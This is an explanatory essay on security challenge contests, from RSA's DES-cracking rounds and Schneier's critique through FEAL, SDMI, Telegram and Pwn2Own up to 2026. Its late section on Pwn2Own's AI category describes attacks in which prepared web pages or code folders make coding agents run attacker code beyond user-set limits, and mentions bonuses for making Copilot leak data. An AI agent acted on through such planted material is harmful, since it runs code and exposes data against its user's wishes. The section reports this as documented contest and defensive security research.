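1. There are 2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936 keys.
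2. The machine averaged 88.8 billion keys a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 811,000 seconds, or 9.4 days, to try them all.
3. The right key is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so an average search covers half of it and takes 4.7 days. (EFF usually quoted 4.5 days, which assumes the machine's full speed of about 92 billion.)
4. In 56 hours, or 201,600 seconds, the machine tried about 17.9 quadrillion keys, which is 24.8% of the total.

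EFF was therefore lucky, since a search at that speed has about a one in four chance of ending within 56 hours. The 4.7-day average is a better measure of what the attack required. Over a year of continuous use, the machine could have found about 80 keys for about $2,600 each, not counting electricity. By the same calculation, Diffie and Hellman's 1977 machine would have cost about $55,000 per key. Schneier (1998) estimated in *Crypto-Gram* that EFF could build a second machine for about $50,000 now that the design work was done.

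In 1997 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, asked for a DES key that turned one block of repeated digits into another. He did not know of one himself. EFF's machine found one before it entered RSA's contest, which answered in advance any suspicion that somebody at RSA had leaked the contest key. The machine also recovered the keys of encrypted Word and Excel files when EFF knew only which program had created them, so it did not depend on the known opening text that RSA supplied in its contest.

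EFF published the complete design, including circuit diagrams and software, so that other teams could build the machine and check the claim. It published the design only as a printed book because putting the same material online might have been a crime under export rules.

### The last round

American Banker's *Another RSA Turkey-Shoot At U.S. Encryption Standard* reported that RSA's January 1999 challenge offered $10,000 for a key found within 24 hours, $5,000 within 48 and $1,000 within 56. EFF and distributed.net worked together, and EFF (1999) announced that its machine and nearly 100,000 PCs had found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, which won the full $10,000. At their average speed, they had only about a one-in-four chance of finishing within a day.

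The table compares the rounds. Elapsed times depend heavily on luck, so the sixth column shows how long each winner would take to search half the keys at its top speed.

| Round | Winner | Time taken | Keys searched | Top speed (keys per second) | Average search at top speed | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | DESCHALL | 140 days from opening | 25% | 7 billion | 60 days | $10,000 |
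| January 1998 | distributed.net | 39 days | 88% | 34 billion | 12 days | $5,000 |
| July 1998 | EFF | 56 hours | 25% | 93 billion | 4.5 days | $10,000 |
| January 1999 | EFF and distributed.net | 22 hours | 22% | 250 billion | 40 hours | $10,000 |

The prizes cannot have been the main attraction. EFF spent about twenty times the prize it won in July 1998. That December, Schneier wrote that contests like RSA's succeeded because researchers already wanted to do the work, and the contests only drew attention to it.

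### What changed, and what was already under way

Cryptographers already knew that a purpose-built machine could break DES. Wiener had published a price for one in 1993, and EFF described its own machine as "nothing revolutionary". But officials had told Congress that breaking DES took thousands of computers and several months, and EFF chose its project to test that claim. The claim was no longer credible after EFF, a small charity, broke DES with one machine in under three days. EFF accused the officials of lying or incompetence. The public record is not enough to determine which, because parts of the 1997 testimony are blacked out and the NSA did not disclose what machines it had.

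The price also let people work out their own risk. A bank could compare $210,000, or $2,600 a key, with the value of the transfers it was protecting. Because the method was to try every key, the makers of DES products had no flaw to patch and needed longer keys. Trei (1998), in *Thoughts on the demise of DES*, declared the cipher "dead" and credited EFF's machine with the fatal blow.

The committee that writes data security standards for American banks announced it would speed up its move to triple DES, citing the new brute-force attacks and other industry needs. Triple DES applies the cipher three times with two or three different keys. In October 1999 NIST made it the preferred method for federal agencies and allowed single DES only in older systems.

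The Clinton administration also loosened export rules. In September 1998, two months after EFF's win, it announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery, and in January 2000 it lifted most of the remaining limits on key length. It is hard to say how much EFF's machine contributed, because software companies had been lobbying for such changes for years. The government also gave up little with the 1998 change once any well-funded organisation could read DES traffic.

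The search for a successor to DES began independently of the contest. NIST began planning the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 1996 and announced the process on 2 January 1997, the same day that RSA announced its first DES contest. By the time EFF won, cryptographers had submitted their candidates, and NIST published the finished standard in 2001 with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The bank committee's work on triple DES had also started years earlier. The contest made both plans look more urgent.

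Kocher was impressed that after more than 23 years of research, trying every key was still the only practical attack on DES. He thought it irresponsible to install new single-DES systems for valuable data, but often reasonable to keep existing ones for a while. Many banks kept them, and American Banker described 56-bit DES as "well entrenched" just before the 1999 round. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

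## Contests whose rules settled little: FEAL, SDMI and Telegram

Unlike RSA, which could accept a winner, many companies in the 1990s ran contests hoping that nobody would win, then advertised the unclaimed prize as proof of strength. Schneier criticized the practice in his essay "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests" in December 1998, five months after EFF's machine found its key.

### The case against contests

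Schneier's first complaint was that the rules were unfair. Under Kerckhoffs' principle the attacker knows everything except the key, and cryptographers count any weakness as a finding, even if the attack is too slow to use. Contest sponsors gave attackers much less information and accepted fewer kinds of result. Jaws Technologies, for example, published an encrypted file without explaining its algorithm and offered a prize for the original text. Few academics will spend weeks reconstructing a secret algorithm before they can look for flaws (Schneier found such work "tedious and boring"), so a bad cipher can look strong for years. Schneier listed six systems, including the DVD cipher and the Netscape browser's random number generator, that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked.

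Nobody controlled how contestants did the analysis, either. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest may do 1,000 hours of distinct work, or they may all try the same things. Some may lack the relevant skills, and if nobody wins, the sponsor can't tell how much useful analysis they did.

The prizes were also too small. At $125 an hour, which Schneier called conservative, $10,000 pays for two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, not enough even to read through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for 20 weeks, which might make the contest worth a look but would not cover a thorough analysis. A $1 million prize would start to be interesting, but few sponsors could afford one. Even these figures overstate what a prize is worth to a contestant, because a consultant is paid for the hours worked, while a contestant may find nothing, come second or meet a sponsor who refuses to pay. Someone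 who sees a one in ten chance of winning $100,000 should value the contest at $10,000.

Schneier thought the amount of analysis by skilled people was a better measure of trustworthiness, and DES and RSA had received decades of it. He exempted RSA's contests from his criticism.

At the end of the essay, Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his home and takes a book off the shelf. If nobody does, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer, or one found it easier to forge the deeds to the house. Or perhaps a burglar got in, looked around, and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, made that last possibility a separate objection, arguing that some people able to win will say nothing, wait until the product ships, and then use what they know.

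Fair rules do not remove this objection, and a larger prize removes it only if the prize exceeds what the break is worth to the person who found it. The objection matters much more for a product that protects money or private messages than for a factoring record, which has hardly any value except as a record.

### A prize that did not require a break

Schneier was running his own contest at the time. He and his colleagues had entered a cipher called Twofish in the competition to replace DES, and in August 1998 they offered $10,000 in prizes for the best attacks on it. The *Announcement* (Schneier, 1998) set prizes of $8,000 for the best analysis published by the deadline for first-round comments to NIST and $2,000 for the runner-up, as long as the work contained a significant new result. Contestants were not given a message to decrypt or a key to find.

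Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy won the $10,000 prize with a paper on Twofish's key schedule, the part of the cipher that turns the key into the values used at each step. Schneier on Security's *Twofish and AES News* lists the paper in March 1999, along with a technical report in which the designers discussed the finding. The paper did not break Twofish and, according to Schneier on Security, nobody has. If the designers had offered the money for recovering a key instead, they would have had no winner and learned nothing about how much progress attackers could make.

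The Twofish team judged the entries and its decision was final, which was an obvious weakness in the rules. But entrants had to publish their analysis, so other cryptographers could read it and disagree with the judges about its importance.

### FEAL: too little text to work with

FEAL is a cipher that Shoji Miyaguchi and Akihiro Shimizu designed at the Japanese telephone company NTT to run fast in software. It scrambles text eight bytes at a time over several rounds, and adding rounds makes it slower and harder to attack. The 1987 version had four rounds. After a cryptographer published an attack on it, NTT promoted FEAL-8, a version with eight rounds.

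In March 1989 Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, demonstrated an attack on FEAL-8. Miyaguchi (1990), in *The FEAL-8 Cryptosystem and a Call for Attack*, argued that the attack posed no practical threat. As NTT understood it, Shamir had to choose the text that the victim encrypted (a chosen-plaintext attack), and the victim had to use the cipher in its simplest mode with the same key throughout. In a known-plaintext attack, which is harder, the attacker has some text and its encrypted form but did not choose the text.

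NTT's public contest called for the harder kind of attack, finding a secret 64-bit key from 8,192 bytes of text and the matching encrypted bytes. From 20 August 1989 to 31 August 1991, NTT offered one million yen, about $7,000 at the time, to the first person to find the key. At Schneier's rate, that would pay for about 56 hours of work. Anyone who found the key then had to solve five more problems within 500 hours. At that stage contestants could choose the text themselves, but only with the cipher in a different mode, in which NTT said Shamir's attack was no threat.

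(Schneier recalled a contest from the mid-1980s that supplied only encrypted text. NTT's published rules are later and somewhat more generous than that.)

Nobody won, but cryptographers kept breaking the cipher. Matsui (2012), in *Celebrating the 25th year of FEAL*, lists the published attacks on the eight-round version, counting the eight-byte blocks of text each one needed:

| Year | Kind of attack | Blocks needed |
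|---|---|---|
| 1990 | chosen plaintext | 10,000 |
| 1991 | chosen plaintext | 2,000 |
| 1992 | known plaintext | 32,768 to about 268 million |
| 1994 | known plaintext | about 17 million |

NTT had given contestants 1,024 blocks of text, about four typed pages. The chosen-plaintext attacks could not get anyone past the first stage. The known-plaintext attacks needed at least 32 times as much text as NTT had supplied. According to Carmeli and Biham's *Linear Cryptanalysis of FEAL 8X* (2014), the 1992 attack also took an enormous amount of computing.

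NTT may therefore have been right about the question it asked. In 2012 Matsui described the old problem as "unsolved (or forgotten)", though by then a determined team could have tried all the 64-bit keys. But customers needed to know whether FEAL-8 was a good cipher, and the contest could not show that. The rules allowed only four pages of known text, so an attack that used five did not count. Before anyone entered, Miyaguchi had also written that no successful attack was anticipated and that NTT would go on using FEAL-8.

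Matsui offered a new prize of $1,500 with a better design. The target was a variant of FEAL-8 with a 128-bit key, which ruled out trying every key. Contestants could have up to about a million blocks of known text, and the winner would be whoever found a key using the fewest. Yaniv Carmeli and Eli Biham won in 2013 with 16,384 blocks, still 16 times what NTT had allowed. The 1989 contest could show only whether someone succeeded with one fixed amount of text. Under Matsui's rules, even an inefficient attack would have shown how much text was enough, and later attackers could try to improve on it.

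The prize would have paid for twelve hours of work at $125 an hour, yet it attracted Biham, who had helped develop the attacks on FEAL. This is what one would expect from Schneier's remark that cryptanalysts prefer work they can publish, but not from his cost estimate.

### SDMI: a faulty judge and a secrecy clause

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a group of music-industry companies that wanted to stop people copying songs. Part of its plan was a watermark, a slight change to a recording that carries information without altering the sound. A player that followed SDMI's rules would look for the mark and refuse to play a marked song that compression had degraded.

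In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to attack six of its technologies. The contest ran for about three weeks, and Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, gives the prize as $10,000. The fullest account is *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, whose team took part under the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. According to this paper, four of the six technologies were watermarks. For each of these, entrants received a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a second marked song. They had to produce a version of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark.

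SDMI supplied neither documentation nor the software that added and detected the watermarks. Entrants sent their files to automated judges on the web, called oracles, which reported whether each file passed. The oracles had advantages over a panel of company staff because they returned results during the contest and applied the same test to every entry. The oracles' results confirmed that Felten's team had defeated all four watermarks.

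Anyone who wanted a share of the prize, however, had to meet further criteria set by SDMI. A technology counted as broken only if the music still sounded the same, but entrants had no published measure of this to test their work against. After the three weeks, SDMI checked the sound quality by playing entries to trained listeners, known as "golden ears". The team reported that its entries against one watermark passed this test and that people still disputed whether the others had damaged the music too much. By January 2001 the researchers claimed to have defeated four of the six technologies, and SDMI conceded two.

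The other two technologies were meant to detect unauthorised compilation discs. Both went unbroken, but for reasons that had little to do with their strength. The oracle for one of them rejected as "invalid" even the sample answers that SDMI had published as correct. The team reported the fault, but SDMI never repaired it. For the other, SDMI provided no music to examine, so the team did not try to break it.

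The contest also gave entrants less to work with than a music pirate would have. A pirate could buy a player, study it for months and try to restore a damaged mark instead of removing it. The contest setup did not allow that last attack, and entrants had to agree, before downloading the music, to use the files only during the three weeks. Keeping the technical details secret achieved little, since the researchers soon found a US patent that appeared to describe one of the watermarks.

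To collect the money, winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement giving up all rights to discuss their findings. Felten's team declined the payment so that it could publish. OpenAI's biology bounties of 2025 and 2026 had a similar condition.

The team planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes a letter of 9 April from Matthew Oppenheim, the SDMI Foundation's secretary and counsel. Oppenheim warned that disclosing anything learned in the challenge would exceed what the agreement permitted and could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts bypassing copy protection. On 26 April, in a statement with the same title as the paper, Felten (2001) told the workshop that the team would not present it, although the reviewers had enthusiastically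 recommended publication.

By then someone had leaked the letter, and at least one website carried the whole paper. The team presented it that August at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory, because the organisations that had tried to suppress the paper would probably keep trying.

Skilled people entered this contest despite a small prize, little time and bad terms. They wanted to find out what SDMI was planning, and they called the challenge "a valuable window". Their success was strong evidence against the watermarks because they had worked under tighter limits than a pirate would. But the public learned the details only because the team turned down the money and then persisted for months after the legal threat.

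### Telegram: the attacker the rules left out

The brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov launched the messaging app Telegram in 2013 with their own encryption protocol, MTProto. In a harsh review published on 17 December 2013, *Telegram, AKA "Stand back, we have Math PhDs!"*, the security researcher Geoffroy Couprie called the choice of algorithms "weird and unsafe" and complained that users could not detect man-in-the-middle attacks. The Durovs disputed the review, and Telegram announced a $200,000 contest within days.

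Telegram's contest was better in several respects than those Schneier had criticised. Its *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ* offered contestants a description of the protocol, the app's source code and a live log of all the encrypted traffic of a user called Paul. Every day Paul sent a user called Nick a message containing a secret email address. To win, a contestant had to work out the address and send it an explanation of the attack, so an email to the right address would itself show that the contestant had found it. The prize was enough to pay for 40 weeks of work at $125 an hour.

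Contestants could analyse the traffic and send altered packets to the server, but the rules did not let them take over the server or control how Paul and Nick set up their conversation. Telegram promised tools for more complicated attacks only if nobody had won by March 2014. It said it hoped either to find a flaw it could fix or to gain "indirect evidence" that its traffic was hard to decrypt.

CoinDesk (2013) reported that commenters on the forum Hacker News called the contest a publicity stunt, and that one accused its organisers of "blindness and an arrogance that could prove fatal". Moxie Marlinspike, who was developing a rival encrypted messenger, responded by publishing a deliberately terrible protocol and challenging Telegram's developers to break it under restrictions like those in their own contest. His protocol never checked who was at the other end, so anyone able to replace messages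 in transit could read the conversation, but his rules did not allow contestants to replace messages.

Within days a user of the Russian site Habrahabr, known as x7mz, showed how much the restriction mattered. Telegram's optional "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted, so only the two users should be able to read the messages. Their phones agree on a key through Telegram's server, and the users can compare pictures computed from the key to check that nobody has intercepted the exchange. Telegram had added an extra number, supplied by the server, to each phone's key calculation. x7mz realised that whoever controlled the server could choose these numbers so that the pictures matched, and still read the whole chat.

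Telegram acknowledged the flaw on 21 December in *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013). It noted that the flaw would not have helped x7mz decrypt the contest traffic or win, and said the danger was theoretical because Telegram had always controlled the server. Telegram still paid x7mz $100,000. It was right about the rules, but the contest assumed an honest server, and people use end-to-end encryption so that they don't have to trust the company's server.

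Telegram said the extra number protected phones that generate poor random numbers. In *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I've Ever Seen*, Valsorda rejected this explanation because a number from the server cannot protect anyone against the server. He later allowed that the cause might have been incompetence.

Telegram responded well in practical terms. It immediately offered $500 to $100,000 or more for any report that led it to change its code or configuration, even if the reporter couldn't read Paul's messages. After the first contest ended without a winner, Telegram (2014) announced a second on 4 November, with a $300,000 prize and rules that gave contestants control of the server. They could start as many chats between Paul and Nick as they liked and alter anything passing between them. Telegram offered a separate $100,000 to the first person who got either user to accept a forged message.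 It also promised to release the encryption keys at the end so that anyone could check that the secret address had been there.

Nobody won this time either. In *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015), Telegram released the keys as promised and argued that contests give experts a reason to examine the app.

The second unclaimed prize is better evidence than the first because its rules included the most important attacker. But the contest covered less than "Telegram's encryption" suggests. The simulated Paul and Nick did every recommended security check and compared their key pictures over a separate channel as soon as each chat began, which few real users do. Secret chats are also off by default and unavailable for groups, so, as Valsorda notes, most Telegram messages never had this protection.

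A few months after the contest closed, Jakob Jakobsen and Claudio Orlandi audited Telegram's source code. In *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto*, they reported that an attacker could turn any encrypted message into a different one that decrypted to the same text. A modern encryption scheme should not allow this, and they saw no reason to use a weaker scheme when better ones existed. They knew of no way to read messages with this attack, so it could not have won the main prize. It would not have won the forgery prize either, because the rules required a text that the system had not already encrypted in that chat. Schneier had said that contests ignore this kind of result.

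### Reading an unclaimed prize

The most damaging flaw in these contests was that the conditions for winning were much narrower than the security claims people were likely to draw from the results. NTT limited the amount of text an attacker could use, and Telegram's first contest assumed an honest server. In each case, somebody found a serious weakness that could not have won the prize. A reader can check for this flaw by listing the attacks that would worry a user of the product and seeing whether each would win. If any would not, the product could be badly flawed even though nobody won.

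Better rules would still have left the amount of effort unknown. A group that has tried a quarter of the possible DES keys without success has ruled out a quarter of the possibilities, but there is no such measure for a cryptanalyst who spends six months on a messaging protocol and finds nothing. Telegram announced that nobody had won, but did not report how many people had tried, how skilled they were or how long they had spent. The $300,000 prize would pay for 2,400 hours at Schneier's rate, but it is little to a government that wants to read its opponents' messages and has strong reason to keep a successful attack secret.

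## Pwn2Own: breaking software on stage

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest, held two or three times a year, in which contestants attack fully updated browsers, phones, servers and printers in front of judges. Somebody nearly always wins, and the maker of the broken product learns how the attack worked, whereas Telegram could report only that nobody had won its prize. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest. ZDI also buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them to the makers.

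The contest began in April 2007 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. Its founder, Dragos Ruiu, thought Apple took security too lightly and offered two MacBook Pros to anyone who could break into them over the network. When nobody did, ZDI added $10,000 and the organisers allowed attacks through a web page. Dino Dai Zovi, who was in New York, found a flaw in Apple's QuickTime software and wrote a working attack overnight. Shane Macaulay, a friend at the conference, ran it on stage the next day.

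### The rules in October 2026

An exploit is a program that uses one or more flaws to take control of a device. Zero Day Initiative's rules for the October 2026 contest in Cork, Ireland, take an exploit through these steps:

1. Contestants register in advance for named targets, five at most. They must already have earned $15,000 from ZDI, which may also admit up to ten entries from newcomers. Registration closes early if 80 entries arrive.
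2. ZDI installs the latest version of each product with every available update, in its default configuration and set up for normal use.
3. A random draw decides who goes first.
4. Each contestant has three attempts of ten minutes, all within half an hour, and may repair the exploit between attempts. Once launched, the exploit has to run without further help.
5. To succeed, the exploit must run the contestant's own code on the target or retrieve information that ZDI has specified. It must also defeat the product's built-in defences.
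6. The winner immediately hands over the working exploit and a white paper explaining every flaw in it. An entry without the paper is disqualified.
7. The first contestant to break a target wins the advertised prize. If the maker or ZDI can show that it already knew of a flaw, which ZDI calls a collision, ZDI may pay less.

The rules set no deadline for a fix, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* reports one of 90 days, after which ZDI publishes the flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it.

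The entry requirement is new. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) explains that the Berlin contest that May drew an overwhelming number of registrations. The requirement keeps out weak entries, but it also means the contest no longer samples everyone who might have an attack.

The failure condition is easy to check because the audience can see it. Contestants usually make the target open its calculator to show they control it. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, reports that one team in Cork took over a Lexmark printer and played the video game DOOM on its screen.

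ZDI makes the final decision on what counts as a success, but it did not make the products and has no reason to protect their reputation. It has a commercial interest in finding flaws, because Trend Micro sells protection against the ones ZDI buys. Trend Micro says its customers get this protection an average of 115 days before the rest of the industry. ZDI is not fully independent of the makers, however, since some of them help pay for the contest. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, thanked Meta, Synology and QNAP for their support that year.

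### Chrome before 2012

Google released its Chrome browser in 2008 with a sandbox, a restricted area where the browser runs the code that handles web pages. An attacker who takes over that code still can't reach the rest of the computer, so a complete attack needs at least two parts, one to take over the page-handling process (the renderer) and another to escape the sandbox.

Chrome first appeared at Pwn2Own in 2009, when contestants broke Safari, Firefox and Internet Explorer but not Chrome. Charlie Miller, who won that year by breaking Safari, said he had a flaw in Chrome but did not know how to exploit it because of the sandbox. His statement was useful evidence because it came from a skilled attacker who had tried and could say what stopped him.

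Chrome survived again in 2010. In 2011 Google offered $20,000 of its own money for a sandbox escape, and two entrants registered. One did not turn up, and the other worked on a different target instead. Chrome had now gone three years without a break, and TechSpot described the contest as a regular source of good publicity for Google. But the 2011 result was not evidence that Chrome was secure, because neither entrant had tried to break it.

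### The dispute over the second half of the exploit

In February 2012, Google withdrew as a sponsor. Threatpost's *Google Withdraws Pwn2Own Sponsorship, Sets Aside $1 Mil. For Prizes* attributes the decision to a new policy that let contestants enter without revealing their full exploits to the makers. HP, which then owned ZDI, disagreed. "Affected vendors always receive full details for vulnerabilities discovered", its research manager Aaron Portnoy told InternetNews for *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?*

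The two sides were partly talking about different things. HP would report the flaw that a contestant used to take over the renderer, but the contestant could keep the sandbox escape secret. HP's researchers argued that escapes were worth far more than the prize, so nobody would attack Chrome if contestants had to hand them over.

Google was more interested in how an attacker escaped Chrome's sandbox than in the underlying bug. It explained in Chromium Blog's *Pwnium* (2012) that a working exploit takes much more effort than finding a potential bug, and that studying the complete attack would help it strengthen the sandbox and its automated tests. It set up its own contest, Pwnium, at the same conference, with up to $1 million in prizes and $60,000 for each full Chrome exploit.

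The two contests ran side by side in March 2012, which allowed a rough comparison. At Pwn2Own, the French company VUPEN broke Chrome on the first day and won the $60,000 top prize. VUPEN, which sold exploits to police and intelligence agencies, kept the sandbox escape to itself. Its head, Chaouki Bekrar, told Forbes that the company would not share the exploit with Google "for even $1 million". At Pwnium, Sergey Glazunov and a teenager using the name Pinkie Pie each handed over a complete exploit for the same amount VUPEN had won.

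Both contests showed that skilled people could break Chrome, but only the Pwnium entries gave Google everything it needed to stop those attacks from working again. VUPEN's customers could keep using its sandbox escape until someone else found it or Google happened to remove it. A challenge can therefore publicly refute a security claim without making users safer if the winner is allowed to withhold part of the attack.

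Chris Evans of Google's Chrome security team criticised Pwn2Own's rules in scarybeastsecurity's *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (2012). The title's claim held for Glazunov and Pinkie Pie but not for VUPEN, which had other buyers. Evans also noticed that the runners-up seemed to have waited to see whether their single zero-day would be enough to win a prize. They might have told nobody about it if another team had already taken second place. Evans recommended requiring full exploits, no longer paying for flaws that the maker has already fixed in a development version, and paying a fixed amount for each exploit.

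ZDI adopted the first of these in 2013, and Google returned as a sponsor. The prize for Chrome rose to $100,000, and a team from the British firm MWR Labs won it with a complete exploit. VUPEN won the same amount for Chrome in 2014 and was required to hand everything over. HP's prediction that nobody would attack Chrome on those terms was wrong, at least once the prize had gone up.

Google also held a second Pwnium in Kuala Lumpur in October 2012. Chromium Blog's *Announcing Pwnium 2* (2012) promised up to $2 million in rewards, but Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012) reports a single valid exploit, again from Pinkie Pie, for $60,000. The exploit combined a flaw in how Chrome drew graphics with another in the channel between the browser's processes. Google sent users a fix within ten hours.

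### What the prizes measure

The table gives the main results for Chrome at Pwn2Own. "Renderer only" means that the contestant did not have to escape from the sandbox.

| Year | Prize for Chrome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $5,000 | Nobody broke it |
| 2010 | $10,000 | Nobody broke it |
| 2011 | $20,000 | Two registered, neither tried |
| 2012 | $60,000 (top prize of the contest) | VUPEN broke it and kept the escape |
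| 2013 | $100,000 | MWR Labs broke it |
| 2014 | $100,000 | VUPEN broke it |
| 2015 | $75,000 | JungHoon Lee broke it |
| 2016 | $65,000 | 360Vulcan Team broke it with a partly known exploit, for $52,500 |
| 2017 | $80,000 | One team tried and ran out of time |
| 2021 | $100,000 (renderer only) | Bruno Keith and Niklas Baumstark broke it |
| 2024 | $60,000 (renderer only) | Seunghyun Lee broke it |
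| 2026 | $75,000 (renderer only) to $175,000 (sandbox escape) | No entry in the Berlin results |

Chrome probably became much harder to break between 2009 and 2026, as Google kept adding defences and attackers needed longer chains of flaws. The top prize grew 35-fold over the same period, but this is poor evidence of the change because ZDI sets its prizes according to its budget, its sponsors and the targets it wants people to work on. The top prize fell by a third between 2014 and 2016, when nobody thought Chrome was getting easier to break, and the renderer-only prize was lower in 2026 than in 2021.

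WhatsApp is an even clearer case. In Cork in 2025, ZDI offered $1 million for an attack on the messaging app that needed no action by the victim. One team registered but withdrew before going on stage. A year later, the app was still unbroken at the contest, but the prize for such an attack was $300,000. WhatsApp is unlikely to have become 70% easier to break in that time. Its owner, Meta, had been a partner in the 2025 contest.

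Payments can also vary within one contest. In Berlin in May 2026, five contestants found different ways for an ordinary user to take full control of Windows 11. The first received $30,000, the next two $15,000 each and the last two $7,500 each, because ZDI reduces the payment for later wins on the same target. The random draw decided much of that difference, so the payments don't measure how hard each attack was relative to the others.

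A successful entry shows that a capable team would give up a working attack for the money and publicity on offer. A lack of entries is harder to interpret. *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (Antipov, 2026) reports that nobody registered to attack Apple's iPhone 17 in Cork in 2026, although a remote attack would have won up to $300,000. The phone may be very hard to break, but somebody with a working attack could also have found a buyer who paid more. In 2019 Zerodium, a company started by VUPEN's founders, was advertising $2 million for a remote attack on an iPhone.

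The lack of a demonstrated Chrome exploit in Berlin in 2026 is ambiguous for another reason. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that the contest ran out of slots, so there may have been a Chrome exploit that ZDI had no time for. Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese team DEVCORE won $175,000 for using four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft Edge, which uses the same underlying code as Chrome. It is unclear from the published result whether those flaws were in the shared code or in Microsoft's additions.

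### Results in 2025 and 2026

ZDI's spring contest, now in Berlin, focuses on business software, and its autumn contest in Cork focuses on phones and other devices. ZDI also runs a contest for cars.

| Contest | Total paid | Zero-days | Average per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, May 2025 | $1,078,750 | 28 | $38,500 |
| Cork, October 2025 | $1,024,750 | 73 | $14,000 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | $1,298,250 | 47 | $27,600 |
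| Cork, October 2026 | $1,262,000 | 98 | $12,900 |

The number of zero-days rose by two thirds in Berlin and by a third in Cork. These totals depend on how many people enter and what they may attack, so the rise doesn't mean the software got worse. The Zero Day Initiative counted more than 60 entries in Cork in 2026, with more attempts on phones than ever before. The average prizes mostly reflect the choice of targets. Hacking a printer in Cork was worth $20,000, and hacking a Microsoft Exchange mail server in Berlin was worth $200,000.

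ZDI published every attempt at Berlin in 2026, so the failures can be counted too, whereas Telegram published nothing comparable. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists 49 entries in its daily results, of which 36 won money, eight failed and five withdrew. The payments listed for the last day add up to $10,000 less than the announced total, so the list may lack an entry.

A failed attempt is weak evidence that the software is secure. Contestants failed against Safari and Firefox, for instance, and Childs says both times that they could not get the exploit working in the time allowed. A criminal with the same unreliable exploit could keep trying for weeks on thousands of victims. A withdrawal is even less informative, because the contestant may have found a mistake, or the maker may have removed the flaw in an update just before the contest. The rules require the latest version, so a routine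 update can undo months of preparation.

Ten of the 36 paid entries involved at least one flaw that somebody had already reported. In some of these collisions another contestant had reported the flaw, and in others the maker knew about it but had not yet released a fix. In Cork a collision cost the team Xint $150,000, half the prize for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10 phone. Collisions also give the maker information that the prize does not. If separate teams keep finding the same flaw, it must be fairly easy to find. If they all bring different ones, as with Windows 11, there are probably many more.

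### AI software, but not AI refusals

ZDI added an AI category in Berlin in 2025, and contestants found seven zero-days in that category. For 2026, the organisers split it into four (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*): databases that AI systems use, programs for running models on one's own computer, software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and coding agents. A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read files, write code and run commands for a programmer.

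To attack a coding agent, the contestant prepares material that a programmer might ask the agent to work on, such as a web page or a folder of code. The agent has to handle this material during a common task. The contestant wins if the material makes the agent's software run the contestant's code outside the limits the user has set.

The flaw has to be in the program around the AI model rather than in the model itself, for example in the way the program checks permissions or passes a file name to another tool. Zero Day Initiative's Berlin rules explicitly excluded jailbreaks that do not cross a security boundary. The October rules went further and excluded any prompt that coerces a model into doing something malicious. Under those rules, prompts should also work whichever model is inside the agent.

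The Berlin contest also offered $50,000 bonuses for making Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data or take unauthorised actions. Contestants could claim a bonus only after breaking into Word, Excel or another Office program by conventional means.

At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, ten of eleven attempts on coding agents won money. Contestants broke OpenAI's Codex four times and Cursor twice. The three successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code and one on the company's desktop app all used flaws that were already known. In Cork, a team broke Codex again with a single flaw.

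These results matter to programmers who run such agents on their own computers. But the contest did not test whether the model inside an agent would explain how to make a pathogen, so neither a win nor a failure in this category is evidence for or against a safeguard claim. An AI company with excellent safeguards could still release a badly written coding tool, and fixing every flaw found at Pwn2Own would not strengthen weak safeguards.

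### Ten minutes on stage

The time an attack takes on stage at Pwn2Own, which news reports often mention, is almost meaningless as a measure of effort. Charlie Miller broke into a MacBook Air in two minutes in 2008 and exploited Safari in seconds the next year. He had found the 2009 flaw while preparing for the 2008 contest and had kept it for a year. VUPEN's attack on Chrome in 2012 took less than five minutes on stage, but the company said it had spent about six weeks finding the flaws and writing the exploit.

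The DES contests timed the attack itself, so EFF's 56 hours were a useful guide to how long the next key would take. At Pwn2Own, the clock starts after all the difficult work is done. Every winning attack also looks fast because any attack that exceeds the ten-minute limit loses.

ZDI could easily collect better information about the effort behind each exploit. Contestants must already submit a white paper describing the flaws, the techniques and the conditions under which the exploit works, with comments on the relevant code, but the rules do not require them to say how many people worked on the exploit or for how long. Contestants might exaggerate or forget, and some would prefer not to tell competitors, but even rough figures would be more useful than the time on stage.

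The number of flaws in an exploit is sometimes used as a stand-in for difficulty, but five easy flaws can take less work than one difficult one. Dai Zovi needed one flaw in 2007, Pinkie Pie needed two for Pwnium 2, and Tsai chained four to escape Edge in Berlin in 2026. At the same Berlin contest, a team used five flaws to break LM Studio, a program for running AI models at home, and won $40,000.

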